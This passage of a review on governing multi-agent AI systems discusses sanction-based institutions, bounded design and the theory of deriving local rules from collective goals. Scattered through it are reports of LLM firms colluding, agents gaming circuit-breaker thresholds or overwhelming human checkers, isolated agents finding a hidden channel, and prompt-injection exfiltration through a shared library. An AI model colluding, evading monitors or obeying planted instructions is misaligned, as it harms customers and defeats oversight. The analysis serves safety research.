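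| Graduated sanctions | First a notice, then a slower queue, then suspension |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | A fast ruling when two agents claim the same slot |
| Outside recognition of the users' right to organise | Other departments respect the group's limits |
| Nested layers for larger systems | The group's limits fit within company-wide ones |

Monitoring and graduated sanctions are easy to program. Self-government is harder to transfer to agents, because Ostrom's fishers managed their own livelihoods, while agents work for somebody else. Törnberg addresses this with Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday actions, collective-choice rules govern how those rules are made, and constitutional rules determine who has authority. People would keep authority over the agents' purposes and the acceptable risks, and agents could decide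 how to do the work.

Another difficulty is that an agent's identity is easy to change. Its owner can delete it, copy it or run it under a new name, so reputation restrains it less than it restrains a fisher who cheats and has to face the same neighbours next season. Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate agents accountable.

Törnberg proposes seven principles for AI institutions, drawn from Ostrom's work and from research on science and organisations. For instance, agents should contribute to the shared goods they use, and should judge independently before they see each other's verdicts. In a journal for AI researchers, an operator could earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them on submissions. Törnberg expects that agents might write shallow reviews or trade favours, so the reviews might also need to be checked. He designed and runs such a journal, MoltJournal,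 but presents it as an illustration and reports no results. He regards all seven principles as hypotheses, to be tested by running matched populations of agents under different rules.

### Rules with an "or else"

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, turn the institutional approach into something programmers can build. They assume that agents may ignore or work around instructions when it pays to do so. Designers should therefore change what pays. In their notation, an agent i normally gets a payoff uᵢ(a) when the group takes the actions a. An institution subtracts a sanction Sᵢ(a) for breaking the rules:

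uᵢ′(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

If an institution catches every violation and the penalty is larger than the most an agent could gain by breaking a rule, no agent has a reason to break it alone. If the institution catches only some violations, the condition becomes pS ≥ G, where p is the probability of being caught, S is the penalty and G is the gain. For example, when cheating brings in an extra $100 and the institution catches one case in four, the penalty has to be at least $400. For collusion, G is the gain from breaking the rules together, which can be much larger than one agent's gain from acting alone.

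Their institution has three parts. The governance graph shows the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. The manifest is a public file that lists the rules. The governance engine applies them, using an "Oracle" that looks for violations in public records and a "Controller" that imposes the consequences.

The manifest uses a grammar for rules that Ostrom developed with the political scientist Sue Crawford. A complete rule states whom it covers, what it requires, permits or forbids, under what conditions it applies, and what happens if it is broken. For example, a firm must choose its output independently, and if the Oracle finds evidence of collusion, the firm's status changes from active to warned. A prompt that tells an agent not to collude, without stating a consequence, is what Crawford and Ostrom call a norm rather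 than a rule.

The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose, but it treats an odd price and systematic fraud alike. A graph that adds a warning, a fine and ways for the agent to earn its standing back allows a proportionate response, but it has at least 18 settings. Pierucci and colleagues admit that there is no standard design, so part of the alignment problem becomes finding the right graph.

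### A test in a market with two firms

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, the same group tested the approach on a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply. The firms saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes between rounds, but could not message each other. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models in such a market often divide it up, with each firm taking over one product.

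The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, the governance engine monitored the market, and each firm received a notice every round about its standing, possible penalties and how to recover. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

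The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings had 15 runs under every regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). They based the score on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product. Both were measured relative to what the firms would have done if each had responded in its own best interest to the other's output.

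| Regime | Mean score | Strong or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean score for all six pairings. A cautious test that treats each pairing as one observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six observations. The written ban had mixed effects. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

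The agents responded much more to fines than to a plain prohibition, which supports steering. It is less clear that they stopped colluding. The Oracle looked for specialisation and dominance, and the score was based on the same measures, so the experiment cannot show whether the firms found ways to cooperate that neither the Oracle nor the score would detect. The third regime was also the only one that gave the firms fresh feedback every round, so the fines may not explain all of the difference. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have helped to separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

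The score also doesn't measure whether customers get a good deal. Lin and colleagues set the price at 100 − Q/2, where Q is total output, and unit costs at 40 and 50. Under standard competition, the firms would make about 47 and 27 units of each product, at a price of about 63. The agents often settled near 80 and 5 instead. That counts as severe on the scale, but customers would pay 57.5, less than under standard competition. Market division may still be dangerous, since a firm without a rival can raise its price later. Because the scale measures market structure, a regulator would also want to know what people paid.

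The engine had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of punishment was not enough on its own. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that their simple market with two firms leaves out contracts, new competitors and private information.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

In the experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, tuned the fines in advance and ran the engine. A real market would need someone to do all this for agents whose owners have conflicting interests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever controls the central registry, ledger and circuit breakers becomes a target. A company or a group of agents could capture whoever is in control, and might then switch off the safeguards or use them against rivals.

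One response is to divide the power among separate agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that in many current systems an agent plans its work, carries it out and evaluates the result. He would have different agents set the terms of a task, perform it and judge it, as legislatures, governments and courts do. Separating these roles is sensible, but it gives little protection if the same model fills them all and makes the same mistakes in each. Ruan's working paper also promotes a blockchain platform with its own token, built by the foundation he works for, and the paper's main case study is a design exercise.

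Human checks are also limited by the number of people available to do them. If 1,000 agents each request one approval a minute and each approval takes 30 seconds, the market needs 500 people approving without a break. Tomašev and colleagues think a capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human checkers.

A small, informal simulation suggests that rules and well-meant roles may not be enough. An experimenter used Concordia, a library for simulating societies of language-model agents, to set up a digital economy of 12 agents with cooperative goals and roles that included a policy maker, an arbitrator and a security officer. Within two steps, an agent reported signs that someone had tampered with the timestamps of an audit trail, and a phishing campaign was targeting engineers to steal access keys. In a second simulation, of a national government, the tax authority's findings conflicted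 with the account of a whistleblower protected by the data protection authority. The two agencies together paralysed decisions, even though each was doing its job.

This is weak evidence of sabotage by agents. Concordia is modelled on tabletop role-playing games, in which a narrator describes what happens in the world, and a language model narrating an investigation may well invent a crime to investigate. There were only two simulations, with no comparison runs under other rules. The deadlock is more instructive because two mandates that nobody had reconciled were enough to cause it, even without a malicious agent.

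### Gaming the rules

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that optimise hard to treat thresholds as targets, for example by keeping their bursts of trading just below the level that trips a circuit breaker. They recommend that monitors use changing, hidden triggers, as financial auditors do, and that the market withhold details of its oversight from the agents.

Pierucci and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. Their manifest is public, so that agents can work out the penalty for a violation and auditors can check that the engine follows its own rules. Both sides have a point, because agents cannot be deterred by a rule they do not know exists, but they can work out how much they can get away with if the detector is fully public. Tax authorities handle this by publishing the law and the penalties but not how they select returns for audit. A market for agents could do the same, though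 outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the enforcers were treating everyone alike.

### Whether safety pays

The ten boats in Bariach and Law's story came out ahead because restraint was costly and nobody compensated those who held back. Tomašev and colleagues see the same danger in agent markets. Safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent will often be slower and more expensive than a careless one. If buyers cannot tell which agents are careful, they will choose the faster, cheaper ones, and careful agents will lose business until their owners drop the checks.

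The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that allows an agent to charge more. This works only if buyers care about the certificate and the certificate reflects how the agent behaves after the inspection. Many buyers will not care enough, because the harm from a careless agent often falls on somebody else. Taxes on that harm would help, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that people cannot always reliably estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

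A market can avoid the problem by making the checks a condition of entry, so that every agent in it bears the cost. Its rules apply only within that market, though, and an owner who finds them too expensive can send agents to a market with weaker ones. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want international standards that leave no safe havens.

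## The case for keeping collective behaviour bounded and predictable

Fines and entry requirements are meant to make breaking a rule not worthwhile, but agents can still break it. In the simulated two-firm market, the governance engine still had to step in during most runs. People who favour bounded systems would rather build agents that lack the means to break the rule. They would also connect the agents so that engineers can predict the whole system's behaviour from what each agent can do, and they consider unexpected behaviour a defect even when it is welcome.

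Suppose the six website agents start keeping their "ruled out" file and halve the time they need. The firm doesn't know what the gain depends on, and a small edit to a prompt might end it, as the shared-store experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues suggests. The firm also tested its agents before they had this habit, so the tests no longer describe the system it is running. And when an entry in the file is wrong, the habit hides the fault. The same mechanism produces both the good and the bad surprises, so the firm cannot accept only the good ones.

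It can still use what it has found. Its engineers can study the file, decide who may write to it, plant false entries to see what happens, and then build an improved version into the design. The objection is only to surprises in a system that people already rely on, so engineers can still explore them freely in the laboratory.

### What designers can bound

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper from 2026, make the fullest case for building AI systems this way. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if some constraint stops it from achieving all of them perfectly, or from doing so without cost. A calculator is effectively unbounded for the sums it supports but strongly bounded for mathematics in general, since it cannot prove a theorem. A bounded agent can therefore be excellent at its own job. Designers can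 limit:

- Capabilities, meaning what the agent knows and can work out. They might train it for one narrow task, or restrict how far ahead it plans.
- Affordances, meaning what the agent can observe and do. It may have permission to read only some files, call only some tools or send messages only in a fixed format.
- Resources, such as computing time, memory and the amount of text it can consider at once.

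Some of these bounds are hard, like a permission system, and others are soft, like a penalty for heavy use of computing power. Their effect depends on how the agent works. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess program that looks up positions in a table of past games with one that calculates ahead. Extra thinking time makes the second program much better but doesn't help the first, so a time limit would restrain only the second. Nobody has a general theory of which limits produce which abilities. It is also unclear whether an agent would compensate for one restricted ability by relying more on another.

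### Legible composition

Even tightly bounded agents can form an unbounded system if designers connect them carelessly. Hyland and colleagues want every agent to have a "legible scope", so that people can tell what it can observe, infer and do, and what it is trying to achieve. Each agent would have a contract specifying the inputs it accepts, the outputs it returns, the tools and data it may use, what it must report and how others can check its work. Records would show where each piece of information came from.

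One example is what security engineers call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted web content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction on a web page and send private data to whoever wrote it.

Splitting access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out among different agents helps, but it is not enough if the agents can all write freely to a shared library. Suppose one website agent reads customer logs, another reads web forums and a third emails the hosting company. If the second agent copies a malicious forum post containing a request for customers' names into the library, the first may add the names and the third may send them out. The group has all three capabilities even though no single agent does. A legible design would replace the library with narrow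 channels. The agent with the logs could pass on only response times, as numbers, and the agent that sends emails could only fill in a template. An engineer could then see from the list of channels that customers' names could not easily leak.

The orchestrator needs bounds too. If it can see everything and command every agent, the system again has a single powerful agent. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting it to routing work, having several orchestrators check each other, and passing safety-critical decisions to people.

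### Why limited agents might make a capable whole

Firms, scientific communities and multicellular organisms all do things that none of their members could do alone, and Hyland and colleagues expect the same of well-composed AI systems. Part of the gain comes from specialisation and part from checking. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task without an error about 60% of the time. If a second agent checks every step, catches four errors in five and has them corrected, the success rate rises to about 90%. This assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated and that the checker does not share the first agent's blind spots.

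When a flexible agent solves a new problem, engineers can also give the solution to a narrow agent that repeats it. They can then measure how often the solution works, what it costs and how it fails, which is much harder when a general model works out a new solution every time.

In their safety argument, Hyland and colleagues treat abilities such as coding, planning and knowledge as separate scales. Each task requires a minimum level on each scale, and each scale has a danger level above which a system could do serious harm. A general agent brings the abilities it needs for its hardest task to its easiest one. A bounded system could assemble only the agents a task needs, and so stay between the minimum and the danger level. Hyland and colleagues concede that real abilities may not combine so neatly, and that several modest abilities together may be enough for harm even if none crosses its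 own danger level.

The paper reports no experiments and does not claim that bounded groups are always better. A single agent may do better on a long chain of reasoning that has to stay in one context. According to the paper, the most important open problem in the area is to develop a theory of when a group outperforms a single system on the same budget. Without such a theory, firms and organisms are little more than encouraging analogies.

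### Services in place of a general agent

An earlier version of the proposal predates the current generation of language-model agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. He objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind-like agent pursuing its own goals.

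His argument starts from how engineers work. To build a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, they combine components for vision, planning and speech rather than dividing up a universal mind. Developing new AI systems is also a set of tasks, so AI services can increasingly take it over. Once a collection of services includes one that creates new services, it can expand to cover whatever people want done. The collection as a whole would then have general intelligence without any component needing wide-ranging goals or the ability to modify itself.

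Drexler accepts that neural networks may stay opaque and puts the controls at the boundaries between components. A component cannot use or pass on information it has never received, and this holds along a whole chain of components, even if they communicate in a code nobody can read. He also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task, while penalising its use of resources, removes abilities the task does not need.

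Language models have weakened the race-car argument. Developers now often find it easier to adapt one general model to many jobs than to train a specialist for each, so the model behind a translation service may also be able to write malicious code. Drexler allows for components with broad knowledge and a narrow task, but if only its prompt and permissions keep a translator within its task, much more depends on those restrictions working. Language models have done less to weaken the boundary argument, since even a very capable model cannot reveal the contents of a file that neither it nor its partners have read, unless it can infer them.

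The standard reply to Drexler is that services may combine into something that acts like one agent. An online shop might use four services. The first forecasts sales, the second proposes advertisements, the third publishes them, and the fourth measures the results and sends them back to the first. Each service stops after completing its bounded task, but the loop continues. It tries different advertisements, keeps whatever raises sales and finds ways around obstacles, which might include a new rule against misleading advertisements. No service has the goal of maximising sales regardless of the consequences, but the shop's behaviour may be hard to distinguish from that of an agent with that goal.

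Drexler concedes most of this, warning that coupled services may develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He also sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems. He expects perverse interactions among services to be so common that researchers will know them well long before anything like a superintelligent agent could surprise them. That is reassuring only if the early failures are small and visible enough to learn from.

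Hyland and colleagues instead accept that the components will be agents, which plan and respond to incentives. They would therefore add reputation systems, voting rules and markets. This position is close to that of people who favour steering. The main difference is that these institutions would govern agents whose abilities designers have already restricted.

### ClawdLab's fixed roles and outside checks

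ClawdLab, an open-source platform for AI research groups, implements some of these ideas. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a response to the failures of Moltbook, a social network opened in January 2026 where AI agents could post and humans could only read. Within three days Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers traced them to about 17,000 human owners. One researcher showed that a single agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts. Agents' votes determined which posts were prominent, and these included cryptocurrency promotions and manifestos against humanity. An early analysis of about 22,600 posts and comments found 506 attempts to plant malicious instructions for other agents.

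ClawdLab replaces the open feed with laboratories that have a defined membership and five roles. A scout may only review literature, an analyst may only run analyses and in-depth research, a critic may only criticise, and a synthesiser combines the results. The principal investigator, also an AI agent, leads the laboratory and may do any kind of task. The software enforces the roles, so an agent cannot talk its way out of one. A piece of work goes through these stages:

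1. An agent proposes a task, and an agent with the right role takes it and submits a result.
2. Any member may file a structured critique that names specific faults. The laboratory has to resolve it before a vote can take place.
3. The principal investigator checks the result with an outside tool, such as a proof checker for a mathematical claim or a structure-prediction program for a protein.
4. Only the principal investigator can open a vote. At least half of the active members must take part, with at least two votes for or against, and a strict majority decides.

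The vote is meant to confirm that the work has passed the required check, regardless of how many agents believe the claim. Agents reach the platform's research services through a server that stores the passwords and logs every request. Different roles can run on different models, so a critic doesn't have to share the analyst's weaknesses. Weidener and colleagues cite evidence that errors multiply much more among uncoordinated agents than among agents with structured checks.

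ClawdLab has no orchestrator. Its agents look for suitable tasks every 45 to 90 seconds and choose their own search terms, methods and opinions. Weidener and colleagues object to fixed workflows in research systems because a critic in such a system may be unable to stop a flawed line of work. Nobody can predict what a ClawdLab laboratory will find, but people can know in advance what an agent in each role may do and how a claim is supposed to gain acceptance.

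The weak point is the principal investigator, which can do the work, choose the tool that checks it, judge the evidence and open the vote. This repeats the problem of the overpowered orchestrator on a small scale. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious principal investigator could accept work without proper evidence, and rely on public logs to expose it. They argue that an owner who floods a laboratory with extra agents would only add to its research capacity, since votes cannot replace the outside check. However, those agents could still vote down sound work or delay it with repeated critiques.

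Outside tools can also check some claims much better than others. A proof checker can establish that a formal proof is valid, but a structure-prediction program only gives a prediction, and no comparable tool can certify that a literature review is fair. The paper's worked example consists largely of literature reviews on errors in protein databases. It includes a principal investigator, a scout and a synthesiser, but no critic and no formal objection, so it doesn't demonstrate the adversarial part of the design.

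Weidener and colleagues, who developed ClawdLab, acknowledge that at the time of writing only their own team's agents had used it and they had no long-term data on its performance. ClawdLab is a clear example of a bounded design, but it is not yet evidence that such a design produces better science.

### What predictability costs

The most obvious drawback of restricting what agents can do is that the system may miss discoveries. A ClawdLab scout that thinks of a better statistical test has to leave it to an analyst. On EinsteinArena, KawaiiCorgi reached its record by moving between several kinds of work. A designer assigning roles in advance would have had to foresee that one agent should be allowed to do them all.

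Weidener and colleagues accept that tighter control narrows the range of ideas a system can explore. They built a second platform, Beach.science, where any agent can take up any other's idea and roles are only advisory. It had 52 agents and 924 posted hypotheses at the time of writing, but the team describes it as a prototype with no validated results. Pairing an open space for ideas with a strict one for checking them seems sensible, though neither is proven. Constraints don't always reduce discovery. Station's agents recovered more of the original findings on the box-pushing question with a supervisor and compulsory reviews than without them.

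Bounded systems also take a lot of human work. Someone has to divide the task, write the contracts and revise them when the task changes. Six agents form 15 pairs that might need a channel, and 100 agents form 4,950. Most pairs can stay unconnected, but a person or a rule has to decide which. If the division is wrong, the system may miss the answer, as happened with the three website experts, none of whose roles covered the evening backup. Hyland and colleagues accept lower general capability for the same computing power in exchange for being able to restrict and verify agents. They also warn that coordination overheads can outweigh the savings from using specialists.

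The most important drawback for safety is that limiting each agent may not limit the group. Some limits do carry over to the group. If no agent can reach the payment system, the group can't either, and six agents with 100 database queries each can make at most 600 in total. But agents can get around limits on memory and planning by sharing information. Jones and Hauert's agents made up for their lack of memory with a shared text store, and an agent that may plan only one step ahead can write that step in a file and let another agent plan the next.

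Limits on communication work only if designers know about every channel. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents, for example, found one in a package cache. Hyland and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to test the group as well as its members. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example of two agents that are each safe alone but unsafe together.

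## Whether a desired collective outcome can be specified in advance

Contracts, permissions and fines act on single agents, but people usually want something from the whole group. The firm with the slow website wants its pages to load quickly in the evening, yet it can only give instructions, rewards and limits to each of its six agents. A global specification states what the whole system should do, and a local rule is the instruction, reward or limit that one agent acts on. Anyone who has the local rules can run the system and see what happens. Finding local rules that lead to a chosen result, known as the inverse problem, is much harder. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes it as even less understood than predicting what given rules will do.

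Reynolds could run his three rules and watch a flock appear. To get a flock that always splits into three equal groups, he would have had to guess at new rules, run them, and adjust them. Trial and error works when there are few settings, but ten settings with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, and testing them all at one second per run would take over 300 years.

### Planning for agents that see different things

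Finding individual policies that produce a desired collective outcome can be hard even when the designer knows everything about the environment, as Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. In their model, several agents act at the same time, the environment changes with known probabilities that depend on all their actions, and the group earns a single reward. Each agent sees only its own observations, and its local policy tells it what to do after every possible history of them. The hard problem is deciding whether some combination of local policies earns at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps.

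For two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, so the checking time may multiply with each small increase in the problem's size.

The proof converts a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle consists of a square grid, several types of tile, and a list of which types may touch. The environment picks two cells at random and shows each agent the position of one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its cell without communicating with the other. If the two cells are the same, the agents must name the same tile, and if the cells are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed to touch. The group loses a point for a mistake. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete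 and correct tiling, so anyone who could always plan perfectly for the two agents could also solve the puzzle. The puzzle can be enormous, because twenty binary digits are enough to specify a grid about a million cells wide, which has about a trillion cells.

Planning is much easier for a single agent. If the agent sees the whole state of the environment, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, which is usually manageable. If it sees only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time. For two agents with separate views, Bernstein and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and they expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time. The later journal version, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, extends the result to two agents whose combined observations would reveal the whole state.

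The theorem concerns the worst case, and most tasks do not encode a tiling puzzle. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify easier classes of problem, such as tasks in which one agent's actions do not affect another agent's part of the environment. A computer can solve some of these classes in polynomial time. The theorem also assumes that agents cannot freely pool what they see. Finally, it concerns the best possible plan, while the firm would be happy with a good one, but guaranteeing a plan close to the best is also intractable in general. Designers can still look for plans that usually work, without that guarantee.

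### Checking a rule's long-run behaviour

Another theorem concerns cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life in which every cell follows the same local rule. A natural description of a rule's long-run behaviour is its limit set, the set of patterns that can still appear however many steps have passed. Kari (1994), in *Rice Theorem for the Limit-Sets of Cellular-Automata*, proved that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable, even when the cells form a single line. This means that if some limit sets have a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every rule, whether its limit set has that property.

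Suppose a designer wants the cells to settle into the same blank pattern from every possible start, so that the limit set contains only that pattern. By Kari's theorem, no program can check this for every rule the designer might propose. The earlier result about Life covered different starting patterns under one fixed rule, whereas Kari's theorem covers different rules, and the rule is what a designer chooses.

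The one exception is surjectivity. A rule is surjective if every pattern has a predecessor, so every pattern can keep appearing. For a line of cells with a fixed number of states, an algorithm can decide whether a rule is surjective. Guillon and Richard's *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) proves that this is the only nontrivial decidable property when cells have two states.

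Kari's theorem assumes infinitely many cells, whereas real systems have finitely many. A finite line of cells must eventually repeat itself, so a program could in principle check every starting pattern. But 100 two-state cells have about 10³⁰ starting patterns, so exhaustive checking is impractical even for a small system. The theorem rules out a checker that works for all rules, but it still allows proofs about particular rules. A designer can therefore stay within a family of rules simple enough to analyse.

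### The gap between the goal and the rules

Designers who cannot calculate the right local rules usually write down plausible ones. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger et al., 2024) traces harmful emergent behaviour to the resulting gap between the local rules and the intended global outcome. On its account, a designer approximates twice, first in splitting the true global specification into specifications for individual agents, and again in producing agents that meet those specifications most of the time. Even if every agent meets its own specification exactly, the group can violate the global one, because the local specifications together may not guarantee it.

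Altmann and colleagues use "emergence" for such violations, which makes it a fault by definition. But they also give a more general definition, under which a property is emergent whenever the verdict on the group differs from the combined verdicts on its members. This would also cover the desirable case, in which a group meets a specification that its members do not meet individually.

One of their examples has two agents on a grid, with five coins arranged along a quarter circle. The global goal is to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a coin. The researchers derived each agent's behaviour without the other agent present, as might happen if two companies supplied them. This is how the run goes wrong:

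1. Agent 1 starts at the same distance from the top-left coin and the bottom-right coin, so its rules give it no reason to prefer either. It heads for the bottom-right coin.
2. Agent 2 is four steps closer to that coin and takes it first.
3. Agent 1 turns to the next coin along the curve, which is also the one Agent 2 is heading for.
4. The same thing happens at every coin. Agent 2 collects all five in 20 steps, and Agent 1 trails behind it and collects none.

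Neither agent has violated its specification, which does not include other agents. Altmann and colleagues tried two repairs. For agents that learned by trial and error, they changed how an agent measures distance, adding a penalty when another agent stands on the path to a coin. Here, a penalty of four steps was enough to send Agent 1 to the top-left coin. For agents that planned a route, they penalised steps in one direction across the grid slightly more than steps in others. With either repair, Agent 1 took the two top coins and Agent 2 took the other three. The chase occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average.

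In a second example, two agents had to swap rooms through a single doorway. They arrived together and blocked each other until the program stopped the run at 30 steps. Sending one of the learning agents on a short detour reduced the average to 13 steps. The planning agents needed a cost function containing a cube root of the agent's position, and then took 16.8 steps.

These repairs worked, but the designers had to see each failure before they could fix it. They would probably not have written down the cube-root formula before watching two agents get stuck in a doorway. The coin repair can also fail if the agents' paths cross only just before a coin, because the penalty then comes too late. F\* was easy to state in both tasks, but Altmann and colleagues mention in a footnote that designers rarely have a perfect specification even of the whole, a problem they leave to other fields.

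### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

In the coin example, Agent 1 contributed nothing, since Agent 2 would still have collected the coins in 20 steps without it. If Agent 1's reward had reflected this, Agent 1 would have had a reason to do something else, and nobody would have needed to predict the chase.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define such a reward. They called it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. It is now usually known as the difference reward. If G is a number that measures how well the whole group is doing, agent i receives:

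Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so if only agent i changes its behaviour, its reward changes by the same amount as G.

Suppose ten agents can attend a venue that is pleasant when nearly empty and unpleasant when crowded. If x agents attend, each receives e^(−x/3), and an agent that stays away receives 0. The group's total is G = x·e^(−x/3).

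| Agents attending | Each one receives | G | Change in G due to the last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | +0.72 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.03 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.10 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.36 | −0.09 |

Selfish agents all attend, because even a tenth of a poor evening is better than nothing, and G ends up at about 0.36. Under difference rewards, attendance stops at three, where G is about 1.10. A fourth agent would enjoy 0.26 itself but reduce the enjoyment of each of the other three by about 0.10. Its difference reward would therefore be about −0.05, so it would do better to stay at home and get 0. Difference rewards make each agent take account of the crowding it causes, which is what Tomašev and colleagues want fees to do in their agent markets.

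The difference reward determines how many agents should attend, but not which ones. It also doesn't guarantee a stable outcome when several agents change their decisions at once. If all ten attend and each gets a negative reward, all ten might leave together and then all come back. To reach a stable outcome, the agents need some randomness in their decisions or need to be slower to change them.

Wolpert and colleagues tested a larger version with 168 agents, each of which picked one of seven nights every week and learned from its rewards. A night with y visitors was worth y·e^(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors. They compared three rewards. When visitors split the value of their night equally, the agents spread themselves evenly over the week and every night was overcrowded. In a typical run, the group scored 3.25 after 2,000 weeks. The score at that point was 6.01 when every agent received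 the whole group's total, and 13.05, close to the maximum, with difference rewards.

Rewarding every agent with the group's total is perfectly aligned with the goal, and it eventually reached the best result. It took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards, because each agent's own effect was obscured by the choices of 167 others. In a version where only one night counted, it took five times as long. The equal split failed because each agent could gain by taking more from the others than it added, even though the individual rewards added up exactly to G.

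In the winning arrangement, six agents attended on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all attended on the seventh. This is the correct answer to the problem as written, because ruining one night lowers the group's total less than making all seven mediocre. However, an organiser who wanted a good week for the 168 visitors would not accept it. Because difference rewards had solved the problem of deriving local rules from the collective objective G, it was obvious that G itself left something out.

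### Difference rewards for language-model agents

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing how things would have gone without the agent. For the venue, this means subtracting 1 from the attendance. But in a conversation, removing one message may change everything the other agents write afterwards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit, notes that one must either rerun the task or use a model to estimate what would have happened.

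The task can be run again if the agents' whole situation consists of text they have exchanged. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that a programmer can then go back to any point, change what an agent did there and let the rest of the conversation play out. This would not work if an agent had already emailed a customer. It also takes a lot of computation, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the computation needed to judge individual messages this way grows with both the number of messages and the length of the record. For a conversation of 1,000 messages, removing each in turn and regenerating the rest once would mean writing about half a million new messages.

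*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses less computation to assign credit, by removing one agent's contribution and holding the others fixed. In a team where a "Thinker" reasons about a problem and a "Solver" answers it, the Thinker's credit depends on how much worse the outcome would be without its reasoning.

More commonly, several agents propose answers and a router chooses one. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) compared ways of training such a group. They prove that rewarding only the chosen agent is biased, because it teaches agents to get themselves chosen even when this takes reward away from a competitor. Giving everyone the same reward is unbiased but noisy. A contribution signal, which subtracts a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output, is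 also unbiased and can be less noisy. In runs with nine agents, the agents learned faster with this signal than with a shared reward, and tolerated twice the learning rate. This matches what Wolpert and colleagues found with much simpler agents.

Ben-Gal and Tong's tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. All these methods divide the credit for G among agents, and they need someone to supply a G that a computer can evaluate many times.

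### Robots that build what they are told to

Werfel and colleagues solved the inverse problem outright for one family of tasks. Termites build mounds without a plan or a foreman, each reacting to what others have already built. The researchers wanted robots that work in the same way but produce a structure that a person has chosen. The method has a planning stage, which one computer carries out before building starts, and a building stage without central control:

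1. A user specifies where the finished structure should have bricks.
2. A program called a compiler turns this into a map that gives the final height of each stack and one-way travel directions between neighbouring stacks. The directions may not form loops. Each stack must lie on a route from the entrance to an exit on which no step is more than one brick high, since the robots cannot climb higher.
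3. Every robot receives the same map and the same program. It fetches a brick, climbs onto the structure and follows the directions.
4. At each stack, the robot looks at the stacks next to it. It may add its brick if the stack is still too low, the stacks just before it on the route are higher or already finished, and the stacks just after it are level with it. (It ignores later stacks that lie across a step robots never take.)

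The robots don't need messages about who has built what, because they can infer enough about the rest of the structure from the heights of the neighbouring stacks. This is stigmergy, with the building as the shared environment.

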